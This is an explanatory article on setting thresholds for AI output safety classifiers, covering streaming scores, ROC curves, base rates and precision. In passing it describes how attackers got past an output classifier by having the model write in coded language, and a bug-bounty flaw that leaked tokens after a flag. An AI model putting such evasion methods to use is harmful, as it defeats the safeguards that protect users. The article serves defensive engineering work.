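# Setting thresholds for output safety classifiers when harmful requests are rare

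## What an output classifier does and what its threshold decides

An output classifier is a model that scores an AI system's answer for harmful content. AI companies place one between the chatbot and the user because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on synthetic jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model blocked 14% of the attempts alone and about 95% with classifiers on its input and output.

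The classifier gives each answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher for answers that look more harmful. The company picks a threshold, and the system flags any exchange (a user request and the model's answer) that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the threshold determines how many ordinary users the company interrupts for each dangerous answer it blocks.

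### From an answer to a score

Written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, define what counts as harmful. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless example exchanges from these rules. They then took a second language model, added a layer that outputs a single score, and trained it on the examples.

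A probe is a very small classifier that needs much less compute. Its input is the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers that the chatbot already computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes of this kind at Google DeepMind and described them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A score above a threshold triggers the safeguard there too. Some classifiers don't produce a score. WildGuard, an open model that several research groups use for comparison, returns only the label "harmful" or "unharmful", so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

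A threshold's numerical value means little outside its own system. *TRACE* (2026) uses 0.5 in its main tests of a streaming classifier, while *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) stops an answer on a single score only at 0.975. A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean that nine in ten answers with that score are harmful. Half of the examples in the second phase of HaloGuard's training were unsafe, a far higher share than in real traffic. Developers therefore often choose an acceptable result first and set the threshold to produce it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

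### Request, answer or both

Kramár and colleagues screened only requests, looking for ones that sought help with cyberattacks. This takes little compute and happens before the model answers, but a request that looks harmless can still lead to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A harmful request can also get a harmless answer, as when a model responds to a request for arson techniques by refusing or by explaining how fire investigators work.

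A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content that is recognizable only alongside the request. Anthropic's first system used separate classifiers for the input and the output, and attackers got past the output classifier by making the model write in coded language. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the request that set up the code.

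Cunningham and colleagues therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the request. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, roughly half the rate. This comparison is uncertain because 2 is a small count and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Still, the lower rate is consistent with the new classifier's ability to see the request along with the answer. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

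A classifier that sees both the request and the answer may learn to judge only the request. In most training data, harmful answers follow harmful requests and are harmful from the first word, so a classifier can do well in training while ignoring the answer. In use, such a classifier will flag a polite refusal because the request was harmful. Lenin and colleagues tested for this problem with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier they had trained on conventional data handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They reduced the problem with further training on about 106,000 examples aimed at it.

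The context can also include text that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on those models cover memory, web search results and files, so an innocent question about a document can be flagged because of what the document contains.

### Scoring while the model writes

Many output classifiers score an answer while it is being written, because chatbots display text as they write it. A classifier that waited for the end would flag a harmful answer only after the user had read it, and holding the whole answer back until then would make the product feel slow. After each token (a word or word fragment), Sharma and colleagues' classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system permanently stops the answer the first time an estimate exceeds the threshold.

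The highest score along the way therefore decides. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the scores after each token, the quantity that matters after *t* tokens is

*M*ₜ = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ),

and the system stops the answer at the first *t* for which *M*ₜ reaches the threshold.

The running maximum never falls, so a later token can push it over the threshold but cannot bring it back down. A long harmless answer is therefore more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing by mistake, the system would stop 1.6% of harmless answers that went through 16 checks and 14.8% of those that went through 160. In practice, the risk grows more slowly with length because neighbouring scores come from almost the same text, so the checks are far from independent.

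*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows some of the effect by measuring the streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe answers that a classifier flags at any point while they are still incomplete. On the paper's own test set, which contains models' reasoning as well as their final answers, WildGuard has an F1 score of 95.4% on complete texts (F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right). When it judges each text sentence by sentence, it flags 45% of the safe ones at some point. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, has an F1 of 91.8% on complete texts but flags 59% of the safe ones when it judges them sentence by sentence. Neither model was built for incomplete text, so the larger number of checks and the unfamiliar input both contribute to the gap. The SentGuard classifier, which Yu and colleagues trained on partial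 answers, has an average streaming false positive rate of 7.4% over five test sets.

The threshold also affects how often a classifier interrupts benign answers. One classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) interrupts 28.5% of them when it checks after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, a setting its designers chose to catch harmful answers early. Safety test sets lean toward sensitive subjects, so this percentage does not predict the rate in everyday traffic.

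Designers can reduce the effect by smoothing the scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a moving average in operation, so that one odd token does not get a whole answer flagged. Too much smoothing makes a classifier miss harmful answers that are only a few tokens long, so the system built by Lenin and colleagues stops an answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with long requests, where averaging over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage that taking the maximum would pick out. The rule for combining scores therefore also affects the error rates, and a threshold is only meaningful together with that rule.

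The software must also stop the answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In the bug-bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this error, one report at first seemed to show a jailbreak that worked on every question.

### What happens after a flag

The classifier only flags an output, and the product around it determines what happens next. That response determines how much harm a false alarm does and whom it affects.

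Refusal is the simplest response. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer, and that developers should discard any partial text. When a refusal comes partway through, Anthropic still charges for the request and the text already written. In a few categories, including biology, it charges even when the refusal comes before any output. It does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and only in categories where it measures few false positives.

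With a fallback, the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with many requests to its Fable models. OpenAI offers a similar option for GPT-5.6, which is to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. The user gets an answer, but it may be worse. In Anthropic's apps, later answers may be worse too, because the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

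A flag can also trigger only a second check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that pause the answer during a separate check of the content. If the content is harmless, the answer resumes, and the false alarm causes a short delay and uses some extra computing. The two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the same idea.

Human review takes staff time and lets a stranger read the user's conversation. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain risk levels to deeper automated review and sometimes to people. Lenin and colleagues mention that an operator can also let the answer finish and review it afterwards. Harmless users then notice nothing, but the review comes too late to stop a harmful answer from going out.

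The most serious consequences apply to the user's account. OpenAI may add monitoring, block more strictly, restrict access to certain capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies, which works much like a lower threshold for those people alone. A toxicologist could accumulate flags this way from ordinary questions, with each flag making the next more likely. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and expects its automated systems to flag some valuable defensive work.

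A threshold that is sensible for starting a second check could therefore be reckless for banning people, even with the same classifier and scores.

### Counting the outcomes

A classifier that either flags an exchange or lets it pass can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. These hypothetical figures give the following daily counts, with the harmless row rounded.

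| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 (false positives) | 9,994,900 (true negatives) | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 9,994,910 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier catches 90 harmful exchanges, misses 10 and raises about 5,000 false alarms.

The true positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100. It is called sensitivity in medicine and often recall in computer science. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, here 5,000 out of 9,999,900, or 0.05%. In a streaming system, a harmless exchange whose score crosses the threshold counts as one false positive, whether it crosses at the first token or the thousandth. Each threshold produces one such pair of rates, called the classifier's operating point.

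Neither rate depends on the share of all exchanges that are harmful, called the base rate or prevalence, which here is 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%. Precision does depend on it. Precision, which medicine calls the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 90 out of 5,090, or about 1.8%. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both involve the 5,000 false alarms, but precision is a share of the flagged exchanges, while the false positive rate is a share of the harmless ones.

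The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. In the example it is 5,090 out of 10 million, or 0.0509%, which is almost the same as the false positive rate because nearly all exchanges are harmless. A company can get its flag rate from its logs, but to measure the other quantities, someone has to determine which exchanges were harmful. The example's false positive rate of 0.05% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 90% and the 100 harmful exchanges a day are simply round numbers.

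## ROC curves and the choice of operating point

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Choosing a threshold means choosing an operating point on this curve. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the usable points lie in a thin strip at the left edge, where the false positive rate is close to zero.

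### Building the curve

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful exchanges scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, it flags nothing, so the true positive and false positive rates are both zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and then to 0.8 flags one harmful exchange each time, and the curve rises by a third with each. At 0.7 the classifier flags its first harmless exchange, and the curve moves a quarter of the way to the right. At 0.4 it flags the last harmful exchange, and the curve reaches the top. As the threshold falls to 0.1, the classifier flags the other three harmless exchanges, and the curve moves along the top edge to the right-hand corner, where everything is flagged. Random scores would produce, on average, the diagonal between the two corners.

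Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Squaring every score would change the thresholds and leave the curve as it was.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives this interpretation for medical tests. The small example contains 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange. The classifier ranks 11 of them correctly, missing only the pair in which the harmful exchange scores 0.4 and the harmless one 0.7, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

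With many exchanges the steps merge into a smooth curve. The textbook case has two normal distributions of equal spread, one for harmless and one for harmful exchanges. Take their common standard deviation as the unit, put the harmless mean at 0 and the harmful mean at *d*, and let scores be any number instead of squeezing them between 0 and 1. At a threshold *t*,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*),

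true positive rate = Φ(*d* − *t*),

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

### The slope and the likelihood ratio

If a company lowers the threshold by a tiny amount, the newly flagged exchanges are those that score just below the old threshold. The curve rises by the share of harmful exchanges with such scores and moves right by the share of harmless exchanges with such scores. Its slope at that point is the first share divided by the second:

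slope at *t* = *f*(*t*) / *g*(*t*),

where *f* and *g* are the probability densities of the harmful and the harmless scores. This quotient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score of *t* is for a harmful exchange than for a harmless one. For two normal distributions of equal spread it is exp(*dt* − *d*²/2). It grows with *t*, so the curve is steepest at the left, where thresholds are high, and flattens toward the right.

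Medical researchers often confuse this slope with the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. On the graph, that ratio is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the operating point. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) illustrates the difference using a blood sugar test for diabetes with a cut-off of 98 mg/dL. A reading of exactly 98 is 2.68 times as probable in a diabetic as in a healthy person, while a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as probable.

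The gap between the ROC curve's slope and the ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate is far wider at the operating points that matter for output classifiers. With *d* = 4 and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the slope is about 174 and the ratio is about 1,520. The ratio describes all flagged exchanges together, including those with very high scores. The slope describes exchanges right at the threshold, so it is the relevant figure when considering a small adjustment, which would add or release only those exchanges. The slope is also hard to measure, because real data provide a limited number of points rather than a smooth curve.

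### Why a high AUC can mislead

The formulas give the following true positive rates for classifiers that separate the two groups by 3 and by 4 standard deviations.

| False positive rate | True positive rate, *d* = 3 (AUC 0.983) | True positive rate, *d* = 4 (AUC 0.998) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 46.4% | 81.9% |
| 0.05% | 38.6% | 76.1% |
| 0.01% | 23.6% | 61.1% |

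Both AUCs look excellent, and they differ by only 0.015. In the running example of 10 million exchanges a day, a false positive rate of 10% would produce a million false alarms a day, and 1% would produce 100,000. At 0.05%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day, one classifier catches 39 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the other catches 76.

The AUC is misleading here because it averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a company would never use most of that range. It also measures how well the classifier ranks one harmful exchange against one harmless one, while in use the classifier must pick a few harmful exchanges out of millions. An AUC of 0.998 means that, on average, 0.23% of harmless exchanges score higher than a harmful one. In the running example, that is about 23,400 exchanges a day.

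Two classifiers with the same AUC can also differ greatly at the left edge of the ROC curve. If the harmless scores stay the same and the harmful scores have half the spread, with their mean moved to keep the AUC at 0.998, the classifier catches about 40% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches about 94% if the original spread is doubled instead.

One remedy is to measure only the relevant part of the area. The partial AUC up to a false positive rate of α is

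pAUC(α) = ∫₀^α TPR(*u*) d*u*,

where TPR(*u*) is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of *u*. Dividing the result by α gives the average true positive rate over that range. For α = 0.1%, the average is about 36% at a separation of 3 and 73% at a separation of 4. Researchers usually set α to the highest false positive rate they would accept, according to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, which also warns that the outcome of a comparison can depend heavily on the range chosen. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts a case in which the statistician McClish compared readings of CT scans made with and without the patient's history. The two curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10%, but their partial areas from 0 to 10% did not.

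The simpler remedy is to report the true positive rate at one fixed false positive rate, as in the rows of the table. *Reasoning's Razor*, a study of safety classifiers by Apple researchers (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), reports results this way. It cites earlier work on privacy attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. Some of those attacks had good average accuracy but identified nobody at a realistic false positive rate.

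### The default score of 0.5

Many guardrails are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) describes such a verdict as having a fixed decision threshold. Taking the more probable of the two words amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An operator who can read the two probabilities can turn them into a score and choose another threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 is justified when a score of 0.5 means an even chance of harm and both kinds of error are equally bad. Otherwise, its effect depends on the classifier and the traffic. Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether requests and answers are safe, and tested it on nine public datasets. The model reasoned before each verdict and, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 6.7% of the harmless items in one dataset and 44.1% in another. The average was 15.3%.

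*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) varied the threshold for three models on requests and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The F1 scores of two purpose-built classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. The third model, Gemma 3 27B, is a general model prompted to act as a classifier. Its results hardly changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too much.

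These results show that 0.5 can be a poor threshold, but not that 0.1 is a good one for live traffic. In two of the benchmark's three parts, about half the items are harmful. F1 on such a mixture rewards a classifier for catching more harm but barely reflects how many false alarms the same threshold would raise among millions of harmless exchanges.

The choice of test set can also hide the effect of the threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) screened requests to a small Qwen model using Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies. Their test set had 720 harmful prompts, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest. The 250 harmless prompts, also from XSTest, included alarming-sounding questions such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

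Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 increased the share of harmful prompts the system answered from 2.4% to 4.6% and reduced the share of harmless prompts it refused from 10.8% to 4.0%. Nearly all of the increase in harmful prompts answered came from XSTest, where the share rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. The harmful AdvBench prompts had an average score of 0.98, so most of them stayed above any plausible threshold. A company that tested only on AdvBench could conclude that raising the threshold adds almost no risk.

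The best threshold also depended on the measure. F1 for classifying the prompts was highest at a threshold of 0.60. The average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, calculated with the Qwen model's own refusals counted, was highest at 0.74.

### The Youden index

The Youden index, which dates from 1950, is a common way of choosing a cut-off for a medical test. It is

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate,

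where specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. The chosen threshold is the one with the highest *J*. On the graph, this is the point farthest above the diagonal, where a smooth curve has a slope of 1. A score at that threshold is equally probable for a harmful and a harmless exchange.

For two normal distributions of equal spread, the threshold falls halfway between the means. When the means are 4 standard deviations apart, it gives a true positive rate of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. In the running example, the classifier would flag about 228,000 exchanges a day, of which 98 are harmful. Compared with the operating point with a 0.05% false positive rate, it would catch about 22 more harmful exchanges and raise about 222,000 more false alarms, or roughly 10,000 for each additional harmful exchange caught.

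This happens because the index gives equal weight to the two rates, even though harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. One percentage point of the harmful exchanges is a single exchange, and one percentage point of the harmless ones is 99,999. The index therefore treats one missed harmful exchange as being as bad as about 100,000 false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived the general rule that, at a base rate of *P*, the index uses a cost ratio of (1 − *P*)/*P* for a miss relative to a false alarm. Smits shows that Youden's description of the index as treating both errors as equally undesirable is true only when half of the population has the disease.

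Smits allows that the index can suit a screening programme for a rare disease in which a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. An AI company might likewise accept 100,000 false alarms per catch if a flag only started a second check that needed few resources, but it would have to decide this by weighing the harm from each type of error.

Guardrail researchers use the index too. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxicity classifiers, used the index to choose a threshold for each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, and called the results optimal. Their reported accuracy and recall imply false positive rates of 6% for the BERT-based classifier, 25% for the GPT-2-based one and 3% for the Llama-based one. Even 3% would mean 300,000 false alarms a day in the running example. They also tried a second threshold, low enough to catch all 100 harmful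 items. This raised the false positive rate to 59% for BERT and 83% for GPT-2, but the two thresholds were the same for Llama.

### A cap on false positives

Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the company sets the highest false positive rate it will accept and then maximizes the true positive rate within that limit. The best way to do this is to flag every exchange whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* presents this result for medical tests.

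Each kind of exchange that the classifier could flag adds some false alarms and catches some harmful exchanges. Flagging the kinds with the most harmful exchanges per false alarm first, and stopping at the cap on false positives, catches the most harmful exchanges overall. Any score that rises with the likelihood ratio produces the same order, including the probability that an exchange is harmful. If a classifier's scores have this property, the rule is to use the lowest threshold that keeps false positives under the cap. With a cap of 0.05% and normally distributed scores, that threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless mean, at either separation.

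The company can find this threshold from harmless examples alone, without knowing the base rate. But it still has to set the cap itself by judging how many interruptions are acceptable.

Sharma and colleagues followed this approach for the chemical-weapons classifiers in Constitutional Classifiers. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak collection, subject to three limits on the system as a whole:

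- On conversations with several turns from WildChat, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over that of the unguarded model.
- On single-turn WildChat requests, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

Two of the limits apply to increases in refusals because the chatbot already refuses some harmless requests without any classifier. The group's earlier prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

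The 0.1% WildChat setting that Cunningham and colleagues used is simpler and much stricter, although it fixes the flag rate, which only approximates the false positive rate. Because every classifier had the same setting, the researchers could fairly compare how many attacks got past each one in about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. Their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier that needs much more compute.

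In their two-stage system, they set the first threshold to reach a required true positive rate rather than to stay under a false positive limit. They required the first classifier to flag the vast majority of red-team examples and accepted the resulting false alarms, because a flag at that stage only triggers a second check. A likelihood-ratio rule is also the best one when the true positive rate is fixed and the aim is to minimize false positives.

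A cap on the refusal rate applies only to the kind of traffic on which the company set it. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on general conversation can still differ in how often they flag harmless requests from chemists and biologists. For example, the probe and the external classifiers had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

New data can also push the rate over the cap. In one test, Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of their prompts to choose a threshold that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones. On the remaining prompts, the system refused 14% of about 100 harmless ones, a sample small enough that chance could explain the difference. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a much larger failure in guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless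 cases for either of two models. On 192 new cases per model, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

Conformal prediction is a way to make the cap more dependable. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies it to language-model classifiers. In its standard form, the method compares a new score *s* with the scores of *n* known harmless examples and calculates

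*p* = (1 + number of harmless examples scoring at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The classifier flags the exchange if *p* is at most the chosen cap, α. The probability of flagging a harmless exchange is then at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. A cap of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 harmless examples, because *p* cannot get that low with fewer. The guarantee assumes that new harmless exchanges statistically resemble those examples, so it would not have prevented a failure caused by new templates and formats.

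### Scores that pile up at 0 and 1

All of these methods need a score that makes fine distinctions among the highest-scoring exchanges. Suppose 60% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones get the maximum score of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a false positive rate of 5%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The curve has no operating point in between, so a company that wants a rate of 0.05% cannot get it by adjusting the threshold.

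Chegini and colleagues ran the same classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict, using the probability of the word "unsafe" as the score. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when they set the threshold for a false positive rate of at most 1%, their fine-tuned Llama model caught an average of 40.0% of harmful items across nine collections without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The reasoning version caught none on two of the collections. Raising the limit to 5% increased its average to 46.0%.

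The researchers traced the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores lay below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the wrong verdicts were as extreme as the right ones. Without reasoning, scores often fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold high enough to exclude errors like this one also excludes most of the correct detections.

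*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a similar result for a classifier of images and text. After reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and with a false positive limit of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The paper's own classifier, ResponseGuard, gives a score directly. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and its scores were spread widely enough for the threshold to be adjusted. The comparison covers only one reasoning classifier, and the two models differ in other ways besides reasoning. Chegini and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause because it switches reasoning on and off within the same model.

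Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to state its confidence as a number, but this did not improve detection. At a 1% false positive rate, the stated numbers caught an average of 15.5% of harmful items with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% for the probabilities of the verdict words. Models tend to state a few round values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain helped more. It raised the reasoning version's detection on one collection from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct verdicts still did better overall.

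Reasoning can help in some cases. On a separate task, checking whether answers were faithful to a source text, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the errors in one collection with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. A direct verdict also does not guarantee a useful score. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate classifiers tested, but it was wrong with over 90% confidence on a substantially larger share of the test examples than the paper's own model.

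## Why most flags are false when harmful requests are rare

In the running example, only 1.8% of the day's 5,090 flagged exchanges are harmful. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a good classifier, which wrongly flags only a tiny share of the harmless ones, produces far more false flags than correct ones.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence changes a probability, and it is simplest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a base rate of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides on psychological diagnosis, gives the rule in this form:

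odds after the test result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

When the result is a flag, the likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. In the running example that is 90% / 0.05% = 1,800, so

odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = (1 / 99,999) × 1,800 ≈ 0.018,

which corresponds to a precision of about 1.8%. The flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of harm by 1,800, but the odds were very long to begin with.

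To reach a precision of 50%, or even odds that a flag is correct, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of 99,999. If it still caught 90% of harmful exchanges, its false positive rate would have to be 0.9 / 99,999, or about 0.0009%, which would mean 90 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would be only 2.0% if its false positive rate stayed at 0.05%.

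When most flags are false, doubling the false positive rate roughly halves precision, and a change in traffic can easily have that effect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 1% of harmless requests from WildChat. On harmless requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. If a company's traffic shifted in this way, its precision would fall to between a half and about a quarter of its earlier value.

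The base rate has just as large an effect. The following table keeps the classifier the same and changes only how many of the day's 10 million exchanges are harmful.

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 94.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15.3% |
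| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Many safety test sets belong near the top of this table because half or a large part of their items are harmful. Precision measured on them is almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, used balanced sets, so it recalculated precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is a thousand times the base rate in the running example.

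*Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe items in a test set. The paper's own model then caught 78.6% of harmful requests, more than any other model tested. If 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, about one flag in 6,400 would be correct at those two rates. The false positive rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower than 5%, but it would have to be thousands of times lower before most flags were correct.

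A company can also raise the base rate by screening only traffic in which harm is more likely. Doctors do this when they test people with symptoms instead of the whole population. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on scam defences, suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points. But the classifier will miss any harm in the traffic that is not screened.

### What a score of 0.99 means in deployment

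A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples learns to give scores that suit that mixture. If its scores are accurate there, 99 in 100 examples that score 0.99 are harmful. In live traffic the share is far lower, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let *s* be the score, *q* the harmful share of the training data and *P* the base rate in deployment. Then

odds of harm in deployment = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × [*P* / (1 − *P*)].

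The product of the first two factors is the likelihood ratio, which no longer depends on the training mixture, and the third factor applies the real base rate. If half the training data was harmful, a score of 0.99 gives a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds of harm are then 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. If only 10% of the training data had been harmful, the same score would give a probability of about 0.9%. With half the training data harmful, an exchange would need a score of 0.99999 to be as likely harmful as harmless.

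A company that sets its threshold by capping false positives doesn't need the correction, because the correction doesn't change the order of the scores. The correction matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example by deciding that a score of 0.99 is high enough to ban a user.

The formula also assumes that training and deployment data differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless exchanges. Developers often fill the harmless half of the training data with difficult cases, such as alarming questions with innocent purposes. Ordinary traffic contains few of these, so a high score in deployment may be better evidence of harm than the formula implies. Attackers who write in ways the training data did not cover cause the opposite error, because their harmful exchanges get low scores.

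Exchanges that score right at the threshold are less likely to be harmful than flagged exchanges on average. For example, if the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow normal distributions with means 4 standard deviations apart, and the false positive rate is 0.05%, about 1.5% of all flagged exchanges are harmful, but only about 0.17% of those at the threshold are.

### Psychological tests, intruders and spies

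Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made the argument about psychological tests. If 16% of a clinic's patients have a condition, a psychologist who diagnoses nobody is right 84% of the time. By their standard, a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. They found this hard to check for most tests because base rates were "virtually never reported". *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they also noticed colleagues mistaking the chance that a patient with a certain diagnosis shows a sign for the chance that a patient with the sign has the diagnosis. Reading a classifier's true positive rate of 90% as a precision of 90% is the same mistake.

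One of Vrieze's examples, a scale from the MMPI personality questionnaire, passes or fails this standard depending on how common the condition is among a clinic's patients. One cut-off classifies 82% of patients correctly when 45% have the condition, compared with 55% for diagnosing nobody. When 16% have it, the same cut-off classifies 74% correctly, compared with 84% for diagnosing nobody.

The classifier in the running example makes 5,010 errors a day (10 misses and 5,000 false alarms), while a system that never flagged anything would make 100. A classifier makes fewer errors than that system only if its precision is above 50%.

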